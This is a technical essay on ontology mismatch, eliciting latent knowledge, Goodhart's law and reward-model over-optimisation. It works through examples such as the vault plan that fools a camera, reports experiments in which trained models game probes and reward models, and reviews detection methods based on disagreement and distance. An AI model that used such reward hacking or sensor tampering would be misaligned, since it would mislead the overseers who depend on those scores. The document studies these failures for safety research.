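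The natural response is to restrict the map. If there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* suggests allowing only linear maps. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. One reason for the linear restriction, given in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), is that other parts of a system can probably use information easily if a linear function can extract it. But small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols sometimes store them in a clearly non-linear way, although as of that paper there was no known, established example in a large pretrained language model.

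This is also why the definition of ontology mismatch refers to simple functions. Another safeguard is to test the same map on an untrained copy of the target, which would show how much of the map's success comes from the map itself rather than from what the target learned.

Restricting the map rules out the interpretation that confuses diamonds with eggs, but it doesn't rule out the human simulator. In the earlier vault example, the map that read the diamond and the map that read the camera's image were both linear, and each used a single feature. ARC's argument about large predictors suggests that the simulator may even be the simpler of the two. Restricting the map is therefore a reasonable answer to the objection that truth is too easy to achieve, but it doesn't solve ARC's original problem.

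Engineers could also look at what the predictor does with its representations. One prize-winning proposal in the Alignment Research Center's contest changes the predictor's state just enough to reverse the reporter's answer to one question, reruns the rest of the computation, and checks whether the other answers change sensibly. If the reporter answers that the diamond has gone, it should also give a lower reading for the scale underneath. An interpretation that confused diamonds with eggs would probably fail this check. The result about random networks shows that this kind of check also needs a restricted map.

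Christiano and colleagues offer a similar, informal test of whether an AI knows a fact. Some feature of its computation should reliably accompany the fact, and this should improve the AI's predictions. A predictor that represents tampering in order to predict the faked video passes the test. The critic would also train the reporter on explanations of what each part of the network does, written by experts who trace every concept from when it first appears in training. That would make the reporter use the network's structure, but the reporter would also learn the experts' systematic mistakes.

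None of these replies determines the right answer when the human concept is defective. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that miasma (bad air) causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the researchers would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people call miasma. If a poisoner had chosen the same ten guests, the AI should say no. The researchers regard exactly where to draw the line between these cases as a philosophical question, and they exclude cases with defective concepts from the version of ELK they are trying to solve. An engineer who transfers a miasma probe to the AI still has to deal with such cases, because the probe will also return a score for the poisoned guests.

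## Why does optimisation make a small mismatch costly?

A probe that is wrong in one case out of 10,000 does little harm if engineers only read its scores. It does more harm once they use the scores to select outputs. A system that keeps the highest-scoring of many outputs, or learns from its own high-scoring outputs, will pick cases where the score is too high far more often than one time in 10,000. People call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and usually state it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

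### Three kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it. One of their four kinds requires another agent with its own goals. The other three don't:

- Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy is the goal plus a random error, then choosing the highest proxy also chooses a large error, so the goal is lower than the proxy suggests. A basketball team that recruits by height alone gets good players, but not the best ones.
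- Extremal Goodhart occurs when a high proxy value takes the system outside the range where people observed the relationship. An instrument that reads correctly in ordinary wind may read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limit.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the proxy without acting on the goal. A teacher who alters the grades raises the class average, but the students have learned nothing more.

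Every imperfect score produces some regressional Goodhart, but a transferred probe may produce less of it than expected. A flexible translation map already averages the source's scores, so inputs with a transferred score of 0.7 have an average source score of 0.7. If the candidates resemble the fitting data, the input with the highest transferred score will, on average, score no lower on the source. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat for much the same reason, since a Bayesian estimate already allows for the noise.

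A missing counterpart mainly produces extremal and causal effects. In the vault's fitting data, the diamond and its image always appeared together, but a plan that holds a photograph in front of the camera separates them. If a search picks that plan from a list, the effect is extremal, because the plan lies outside the data on which the score was reliable. If the system produces the photograph to raise its score, the effect is causal, and Manheim and Garrabrant would call it metric manipulation. The remedy for noise doesn't help in either case, because the average the map learned never included such plans.

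A probe that merges lies and honest mistakes into one concept might give every false statement the average of their scores. Such a probe is merely noisy as long as the proportion of lies stays the same. If the probe instead relies on whether a statement is about money, a system trained to lower the probe's score could stop discussing money and keep lying about everything else.

### One bad plan in 10,000

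An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A system proposes plans, and developers carry out the one with the highest proxy score. For ordinary plans, the proxy score and the true value each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.9. One plan in 10,000 fools the camera and has a proxy score of 5 but a true value of −5.

These rare plans barely change the overall correlation. The average product of proxy and value is 0.9999 × 0.9 + 0.0001 × (−25), or about 0.897. The variance of each is 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 25, or about 1.002. Both averages are close enough to zero to ignore, so the correlation is 0.897 / 1.002, or about 0.895. A developer who checked 1,000 random plans would have a 90% chance of seeing none of the rare ones.

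Now suppose the developers choose the best of 100 plans. The highest proxy score among 100 ordinary plans is 2.51 on average. An ordinary plan with a proxy score of x has an expected true value of 0.9x, so the winner is worth about 2.26. There is a 1% chance that the 100 plans include a rare one, and its score of 5 then almost always wins. The expected true value is

0.99 × 2.26 + 0.01 × (−5) ≈ 2.2

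With 100,000 plans, there are about ten rare ones, and the chance of having none is less than one in 20,000. An ordinary plan can beat them only by scoring above 5. Each ordinary plan has a chance of about one in 3.5 million of doing so, which makes 2.8% for the whole set. Such a plan would be worth about 4.7, so the expected true value is

0.972 × (−5) + 0.028 × 4.7 ≈ −4.7

| Plans compared | Chance of including a rare plan | Expected value of the winner | Expected value if there were no rare plans |
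|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −1.9 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | −4.7 | 3.9 |

The last column shows the effect of ordinary noise. The winner's true value is always 0.9 times its proxy score, so more searching always helps, though the true value rises slightly less than the score. The rare plans cause all of the reversal. With them included, the expected value peaks at about 2.4, when the developers compare roughly 400 plans. Developers who had tried 10 plans and then 100 would have seen a clear improvement and might reasonably have continued.

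The rare plans are so damaging because their errors are large. The gap between proxy and value has a standard deviation of 10 for these plans, compared with about 0.45 for ordinary plans. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses this more generally for a proxy equal to the goal plus an error. Goodhart's law is very weak if the error is normally distributed, but if large errors are common enough compared with large values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases.

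Rewards can reverse in this way even without a separate class of broken plans. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with right and wrong answers whose reward scores follow two normal distributions. Right answers have the higher average score (μ_c > μ_w), but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out (σ_w > σ_c). When developers compare only a few answers, the averages matter most, and a right answer usually wins. As they compare more, the winner comes from further up the tails, where wrong answers eventually predominate. The highest scores of the two groups are roughly equal when the number of answers is

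n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Suppose the averages are 1 and 0 and right answers have a spread of 1. Then n* is about 3,000 if wrong answers have a spread of 1.25, but about 7 if their spread is 1.5. So a modest change in how erratically the reward model scores wrong answers can determine whether a large search helps or harms. A reward model that lacks a relevant concept might well score wrong answers more erratically, although Yano and colleagues did not study where the spread comes from. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three alternatives to this reversal: the true reward may rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

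Training changes how often a system produces each plan, so a rare plan can become common. Developers often penalise a system for moving away from its original behaviour. If this training reaches its optimum, each output's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. In the example above, λ = 1 raises the share of bad plans from 0.01% to 0.9%, which hardly matters. With λ = 1/2, their share is 23%, and the average true value is 0.24 instead of 1.8 without them. With λ = 1/3, their share is 78% and the average true value is −3.3. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of the same effect with three possible outputs, where the least acceptable one has a probability of only 2% before training but gets the highest reward.

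### What new concepts add

In the example, the frequency of bad plans was given, but a new concept in the target can raise it. A system with a single feature for "the diamond is there and the camera shows it" can't represent a plan that changes one without the other, so it will propose such a plan only by accident. A system that represents the diamond and the image separately can predict which actions affect each, and can compare plans that differ only in whether the two match. The source's score doesn't distinguish the diamond from the image, so it gives the system no reason to prefer plans in which they match.

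Suppose the target proposes camera-fooling plans one time in 100 instead of one in 10,000. The highest-scoring of just 100 plans then has an expected true value of −2.3. The correlation between proxy and true value among the target's plans is 0.52, so a test on those plans would reveal the problem. But engineers who tested the proxy on plans from the source, which might never propose fooling the camera, would still measure a correlation of 0.9.

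Most new concepts, such as the distinction between carbon-12 and carbon-14, are probably harmless in this respect. A new concept is dangerous when it lets the target change the score independently of what people value.

A system can also exploit a reward without any concept of what it is doing. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that scored well more likely, including a trick the system first produced by chance. A new concept makes the trick easier to find and to repeat in new situations, but a mismatch between two systems can be harmful even if both lack the concept.

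### How far a reward model can be pushed

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true reward, but collecting enough human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score and recorded the gold model's score.

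They measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For choosing the best of n answers, it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 3.6 for n = 100 and about 10 for n = 60,000. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data, and differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and falls back to zero at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, it would peak at d = 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000, which is good evidence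 that it isn't just a flexible curve fitted after the fact.

If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, the expected gold score would always rise with the proxy score. The gold score fell, so either the noise had a different distribution or the Goodhart effect was not purely regressional.

Larger proxies and more data helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were of little use. The two models being optimised, with 6 billion and 1.2 billion parameters, reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is some evidence that a more capable model does not automatically exploit a reward model more. But both models came from the GPT-3 family and wrote ordinary answers to instructions, so the larger one may have had few relevant concepts that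 the smaller one lacked.

Overoptimisation also occurs in some newer methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak gold score depends on the amount of preference data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and used each to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold score grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation,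 compared with 57% for a straight line in M. Using log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the data can't rule out some similar formulas.

On this curve, returns from extra data diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, and another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would raise it only to 4.34. Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on how much optimisation the data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where K is the KL divergence from the original model that developers allow, so moving further from that model gains nothing once K exceeds about log M.

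Their theory also helps to distinguish a shortage of data from a mismatch in concepts. The proxy in their proof is the average true reward given the comparisons, so the expected true reward of a chosen answer equals its expected proxy score. More optimisation may therefore stop helping, but it can't make the chosen answers worse on average. The true reward can fall only if the proxy is systematically too high for some of the answers that optimisation favours. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes such errors to atypical answers that appear only in large samples, and for which the reward model relies on spurious correlations or had too little training data. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise found in robot experiments that choosing among more candidate actions increasingly favoured those with over-optimistic scores.

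None of these experiments isolates ontology mismatch. A proxy with 12 million parameters very likely can't make some of the distinctions that a gold model with 6 billion can, but it also makes estimation errors, and the curves show the combined effect of both. Collecting more of the same comparisons should reduce only the estimation errors. Limiting how far the system may move reduces the damage, but as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, it doesn't repair the proxy.

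### Rewards reused for images and video

Image generators provide a fairly direct test of reusing a reward to train another system. Many start from random noise and remove it step by step. They work on a compressed code for the image, called a latent, which a separate decoder turns into pixels. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from such a generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), and trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons of images. The reward model adds some noise to a latent, passes it through the generator's layers, and computes a score from the activations at several of them.

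They then used this reward to train a larger generator, SD3.5-L, by adjusting the generator in the direction that raised the score. The score rose steadily, and so did the score from PickScore, a separate model of human preferences that wasn't used in the training. This is good evidence that a reward built from one generator's activations can improve another generator, at least at first.

The conditions were favourable, however, because the two generators use compatible latents. The reward model could process the larger generator's output without translation, so coordinate mismatch was hardly an issue. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the reward would work for a generator with different latents. PickScore is also an imperfect check. It agreed with human choices 69% of the time on average across four benchmarks, slightly less often than the reward model it was used to check (71%). If both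 models overrate the same kind of image, their scores will rise together as that kind becomes more common.

The same reward did fail in longer training, even on SD3.5-M, the generator it was built from, so the failure didn't require a difference between source and target. After several hundred steps of reinforcement learning, PickScore levelled off or declined. The generator added people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and drifted towards an anime style when the prompt didn't ask for a realistic one. The reward model tended to score images with people more highly, so adding a person raised the score whether or not it improved the picture. Liu and colleagues report these failures only for SD3.5-M, and their experiment with SD3.5-L doesn't show whether the larger generator would develop the same problems, or different ones, in a longer run.

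In video generation, the reused score may never have measured the intended concept. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns to predict an abstract representation of the next part of a video from the preceding frames. The model's "surprise" is high when its prediction is poor. Since a cup that floats off a table should be surprising, researchers have used low surprise as a reward for physically plausible video. They generate several versions of a scene, sometimes 16, and keep the least surprising one.

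This often helps, but surprise also depends on perceptual factors unrelated to physics. The selected videos still failed to show some abrupt events, such as a bottle overflowing or a lit match bursting a balloon, and they often got mirrors and siphons wrong. A real balloon bursts suddenly, so a video where it never bursts might well be easier to predict. If so, a stronger search for low surprise could make such scenes less realistic. The failures don't establish this, because the generator may have produced no good version to choose from.

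### Selecting with a probe and training on it

A probe's score can be used in the same two ways, to choose among a model's outputs or to train the model. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, used one probe for both. Their model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to reach a target by doing arithmetic on three or four given numbers, using each exactly once. A short program can check any answer, so they always knew the true accuracy.

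They first trained the model with the program's verdict as the reward. They then fitted a linear probe to the activation at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether the answer that followed would be correct, with an AUROC of 98%. The probe worked well when used only for selection. A single attempt was correct 54.9% of the time, while the highest-scoring of 16 attempts was correct 67.0% of the time. Selection still worked after a small change to the system. A probe fitted to the model before this training had an AUROC of 95% on the trained model, and the improvement from selection was only 1.8 points smaller.

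Next, they replaced the program's verdict with the probe's score and continued training for 100 steps. They did this twice, starting once from the model they had fitted the probe on and once from the earlier version.

| Starting model | Probe's average score, start and end | Correct answers, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| The model the probe came from | 0.45, 0.99 | 57%, 32% |
| The earlier version | 0.47, 0.99 | 30%, 17% |

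In the first run, accuracy held up for about 30 steps before it collapsed. In the second, it fell almost immediately. By step 20, the probe's score had risen to 0.86 and accuracy had dropped to 19%. This may be because the probe fitted the earlier version less well. But the earlier version was also much less accurate to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that a mismatch between the two models caused the faster failure.

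The trained model's answers show that the probe had partly relied on phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "step by step", which were more common in correct solutions in the original data. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of such wording. After the second run, every answer contained at least three, compared with 15% of answers from the model trained on the program's verdict. The correlation between this wording and correctness had fallen from 0.32 to 0.03. Asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. Training against a probe can also change what the probe reads.

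Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is safer when its score has less influence on training. In one variant, they kept the program's verdict as the reward and used the probe only to pick which four of every eight attempts the model learned from. Accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 58.3% without the probe, a difference that could be due to chance.

Their conclusion seems right as practical advice, but selection isn't safe in itself. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves fall even though nobody trains the model, and in the example of the plans, selection alone turns a gain of 2.2 into a loss of 4.7. Choosing among 16 attempts is only mild optimisation. The unchanged model writes all 16, so wrong answers with very high scores remain as rare as they were when the researchers tested the probe. Training removes that protection because each step makes high-scoring answers more common, and the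 next step starts from the changed model.

The evidence comes from one arithmetic task, and the researchers trained on the probe's score only with the 0.5-billion-parameter model. They could also check the task's answers, which is usually harder with open-ended factual questions. A developer who used a factuality probe as a reward because nobody could check the answers would see the probe's score climb towards 0.99, but would have no accuracy figures to compare it with.

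## Can a mismatch be found or repaired before the reward is used?

A developer needs to find any mismatch before training a system on a reused score, because a rising score looks the same whether or not the system is getting better. Several checks and repairs exist, but most need something scarce, such as a person who can recognise a convincing fake.

### Tests that separate the concept from its correlates

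The most direct check is to build cases where the intended quantity and a likely correlate conflict. For reward models, an obvious correlate is length. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) cites earlier work that found a strong correlation between reward scores and text length. Developers can test for this by pairing short correct answers with long wrong ones. If a reward model prefers the correct answer in 85% of ordinary pairs but in only 40% of these, its score depends heavily on length or on something that accompanies it. Similar tests identified the truth probes that tracked obedience.

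A similar test cast doubt on how Mallen and colleagues had detected Bob's prompts. Every ordinary prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed using the name alone. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 names of each kind and kept the test names out of the detector's training data. Its detector for Mistral 7B then did no better than with the two original names on all but one task, and often did much worse.

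Their data contained another, unintended correlate. They trained the detectors on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, but in the science set the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Removing one correlate therefore doesn't guarantee that a test is free of others.

Testing many correlates together takes many labels. Crossing a yes-or-no concept with five yes-or-no correlates gives 2⁶ = 64 kinds of case, or 3,200 labels at 50 examples each. Testing one correlate at a time takes fewer labels but can miss a probe that relies on a combination of them.

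The more basic limit is that someone has to name the correlate and know the right label. If engineers stage a theft and fake the video themselves, they know the diamond is gone, but they can't stage a theft that only the target could devise.

### Disagreement between maps that fit equally well

Engineers can also search for ambiguity without naming a correlate. They fit many translation maps that agree on the fitting data, then flag the inputs where the maps disagree.

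In the vault example, the target's activation is (c, 3o), where c is 1 if the diamond is there and o is 1 if the camera shows it. If c = o throughout the fitting data, the weights (0.1 + 3k, 0.3 − k) fit perfectly for any number k. Setting k = 0.3 gives a map that depends only on the diamond, and k = −1/30 gives one that depends only on the camera image.

| Situation | Map with weights (1, 0) | Map with weights (0, 1/3) | Difference |
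|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, camera shows it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No diamond, faked image | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond there, hidden from the camera | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No diamond, none shown | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The disagreement exposes both kinds of tampering without anyone having to anticipate them. It doesn't show which map is right, but a single label does. If a person gives the fake a label of 0, only the weights (1, 0) fit.

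This works only if the maps differ. Ridge regression with a very small penalty returns roughly (0.1, 0.3) every time, so refitting on fresh samples of the same data would produce twenty nearly identical maps and no warning. Gradient descent from random starting weights does better because nothing in the data changes k, so each run keeps the value it started with. Engineers can also search directly for two maps that fit the data but differ as much as possible on a new input.

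Maps that make the same mistake as the source will agree on the wrong answer. Once the fitting data include recordings in which a picture fooled the source, only the weights (0, 1/3) fit, so the disagreement disappears even though the error remains.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this for panels of automated judges. In a simplified form of their model, judge j gives an answer the score

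r_j = q + c + u_j

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all the judges share, and u_j is the judge's own error. If the J judges' own errors are independent of each other and of c, and equally variable, then

variance of the error in the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the average squared distance from the panel's mean, so the error c that all judges share cancels out. If five judges have Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, where u is each judge's independent error, their disagreement is 0.08 and their average has an error variance of 1.02. If another five have Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1, their disagreement is 0.8 and the error variance is 0.2. The second panel disagrees ten times as much, but its average is far more accurate.

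Adding any amount to q and subtracting it from c leaves every score unchanged, so no statistic computed from the scores alone can reveal the shared error. The proof concerns judges, but the algebra also applies to maps fitted to one source, because they all share that source's predictable mistakes. Using several sources helps only if they make different mistakes. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, a panel of four judges reduced the error variance about as much as 1.5 independent judges would have.

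Agreement is even less informative once a system is trained to produce it. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for science answers that matched the majority of its own attempts. After 846 training steps, the model gave 0 as its final answer regardless of the problem. In one case, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sugar in its reasoning but then answered 0. It received full reward because all its attempts agreed.

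### Distance from familiar cases

For linear maps, disagreement is closely related to how unfamiliar an input is. Two linear maps that agree on the fitting activations also agree on every weighted sum of them, so they can differ only on activations that are not such sums. The vault's fitting activations are all multiples of (1, 3), so the maps can differ on the fake's activation, (0, 3), which is not a multiple of (1, 3).

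A common measure of unfamiliarity is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(t)² = (t − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (t − m)

where t is the new activation, and m and S are the mean and covariance of the reference activations. A given step counts for more in a direction where the reference activations vary little.

Engineers can also measure how much of the target's activity the source fails to explain. They fit a map g from the source's activations to the target's and compute the residual ‖t − g(s)‖², the squared distance between the target's activation t and the map's prediction g(s). For the faked diamond, the source's feature is 1, so g predicts (1, 3). The target's activation is (0, 3), which leaves a residual of 1, all of it due to the fact that the source missed. But if the target also had a feature of size 5 for dust on the lens, which the source lacks, dust would leave a residual of about 5 × 5 = 25, and engineers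 who investigated the largest residuals first would spend their time on dust.

Neither measure shows whether the unfamiliar part matters to the reward. Sadeghi and Becker's transferred probes worked well although the maps left more than half the variance unexplained. Conversely, one missing feature among 101 of equal size leaves only about 1% of the variance unexplained, even if that feature is the presence of the diamond.

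Better statistics can't fully solve this problem, because which differences matter depends on what people value. One critique of automated ontology identification describes a plan that rearranges an object's atoms into a mirror image of the object. A mirrored diamond is as good as the original, but a mirrored dog would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food. The transformation is equally unfamiliar in both cases, and only someone who knows why people want diamonds and dogs can tell which plan to reject.

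Distance also fails when the activations don't contain the relevant difference. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance would pick out dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the training task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats. In larger networks, measuring distance only along the most useful directions raised the AUROC by over 10 points on average. But the best directions for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image were worse for others, so choosing them required knowing which kind to look for.

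Results for language models are also mixed. For Llama 3.1 8B, Johnston and colleagues found average AUROCs below 80% on every task outside arithmetic, and many were close to chance. Bakker and Louizos compared the AUROC their safety probes lost on new data with the average distance from each new prompt to the nearest anchor. The probes lost 17.3 points when moved from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat, where the average distance was 69.3°, and 9.3 points in the other direction, where it was 67.7°. The larger loss went with the larger distance, but the researchers don't consider distance an established predictor. They also tried taking anchors from both collections. When the model changed as well as the data, this narrowed the gap between the two directions but lowered the average AUROC of the selected probes from 75.0% to 70.4%.

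Such measures may be more useful for deciding what to check first. Duan trained a predictor to estimate how much a probe's AUROC would fall after a model update, using only information available beforehand, such as the kind of update, the probe's original accuracy and how far apart the two classes' activations were. For unseen families of updates, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. Rechecking the 30% of cases the predictor ranked as riskiest caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler rankings did. But the predictor's advantage was small (0.67 against 0.64) for an unseen model, which is the situation closest to reusing a probe on a new system.

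### New labels on the target

If the target represents the concept in an unexpected place, the obvious repair is to collect labels on the target and fit a new probe. This worked for GPT-OSS-20B. The transferred probes had failed, but the model's own probes predicted correct solutions well.

This takes much more work when the cases are rare. If one recording in 10,000 involves tampering, engineers would need to examine about 500,000 random recordings to find 50 examples. Bakker and Louizos had this problem on a smaller scale, because three newer models gave unsafe answers to only 1.0% to 4.8% of BeaverTails prompts. One of the three test sets for OLMo-3-7B contained no unsafe answers, so the AUROC was undefined.

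Labelling the inputs where maps disagree should be more efficient, and in the vault one such label is enough. But Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study of real reward models by Gleave and Irving, in which choosing comparisons by disagreement between the models worked no better than choosing them at random.

New labels also can't correct the labellers' own mistakes, so the problem of eliciting latent knowledge arises again. In Bakker and Louizos's safety tests, Llama Guard supplied the labels, so even a probe trained directly on the target could learn Llama Guard's mistakes. And if the target has split a concept such as "diamond", people have to decide whether a carbon-14 diamond counts before they can label one.

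### Rewriting the goal in the new ontology

Engineers could translate the goal itself into the new ontology instead of fitting a score to examples. In 2011, De Blanc proposed a procedure for doing this with agents whose ontologies are small enough to write down in full.

Each ontology is a finite set of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the state may change, and the resulting state produces an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, A, contains the probability of each observation in each state. The old ontology, O₀, has a utility function U that assigns a value to each state. The agent now believes that a new ontology, O₁, is more accurate, and needs values for the new states.

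De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

U₁(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) · U(old state)

He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two ontologies, not on what anyone has called their states. If the ontologies are nearly identical in structure, φ should come close to matching their states one to one. To achieve this, he also fits a map ψ from old states to new ones and requires that each ontology can simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in O₁, for example, you can translate the current state into O₀ with φ, apply the action there, and translate the result back with ψ. The procedure chooses φ and ψ to minimise

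Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of the matrices. The terms in brackets keep the predicted effects of actions similar, and the last two keep the predicted observations similar. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each observation term, which makes the matrices the wrong size. The version above follows the paper's text.)

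De Blanc tested this on the corridor that turns out to have five cells instead of four. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. He used hill-climbing, which makes repeated small improvements, from ten random starting points. The runs ended in several different solutions, the best of which was this:

| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the third cell |
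|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's actual goal was to stand at the right end, and the translated goal is the same, as most people would expect. The last column applies the same map to a more ambiguous goal, standing in the third cell from the left. The agent would go to the fourth cell, because that cell is now next to the right end. If the programmer had meant the third cell literally, this would be the wrong cell, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the misunderstanding.

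Even the best maps don't preserve the dynamics exactly. In the new corridor, a step right from the middle cell always leads to cell 4. Predicting the same step through the old ontology gives the agent a 36% chance of reaching cell 4, a 50% chance of reaching the right end, and a 14% chance of staying in the middle.

De Blanc's other example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. In a quantum ontology, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. He uses this example to pose the problem but doesn't compute a translation for it.

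He calls his method ad hoc and acknowledges that it covers only certain ontologies and takes too much computation to use on large ones. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, ontologies with different time steps, and agents whose sensors or motors change. He also suggests that an agent might have a family of possible ontologies, with the goal translated into each before anyone turns the agent on. Programmers would have to specify that family in advance. A neural network also doesn't come with a list of its states or their transition probabilities.

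The observation terms favour matching states that look the same to the agent's sensors. In the vault example, a faked diamond looks like a diamond on camera, so these terms favour translating it as "the diamond is there", with full value. The other terms could counteract this if the agent had an action, such as weighing the diamond, that revealed the difference. Without one, the translated goal is likely to confuse faked and real diamonds, as the old ontology did.

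Bakker and Louizos tested how well structure alone can match real networks. They hid the identities of 600 anchors and tried to match them between two models using only the distances among them. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Safety probes transferred through the recovered matching had an average AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 83.2% with the true matching and 54.8% with random ones. But between model families, they recovered only 5% to 10% of the anchors. Transferring a goal also requires matching one particular concept correctly, which a good average doesn't ensure.

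### Searching less, or asking people

When developers suspect a mismatch that they can't repair, they can limit how hard the system optimises the score. This helps only if the suspicion is correct. In the earlier example with one bad plan in 10,000, comparing 100 plans instead of 100,000 raises the winner's expected value from −4.7 to 2.2. If there were no bad plans, the same limit would lower it from 3.9 to 2.3. Developers who don't know how common bad plans are can't calculate the right limit.

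They can also penalise uncertainty, for instance by giving each plan the lowest score that any of the fitted maps assigns it. In the vault, the fake then scores 0, but so does a real diamond hidden from the camera. Little is lost if there are good plans on which all the maps agree. One commenter on ELK similarly argued that an AI can leave ambiguous cases unresolved if it chooses plans that keep the diamond unambiguously safe. But the penalty doesn't correct errors that the maps share.

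Afrin and Shihab tried such a penalty on 120 test problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Five judges scored 32 answers to each problem, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct one for 12 problems. Penalising uncertainty gave 13, too small a difference to show a benefit. Using only the best judge's scores gave 9. The test was also narrow, because the small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems on a single attempt.

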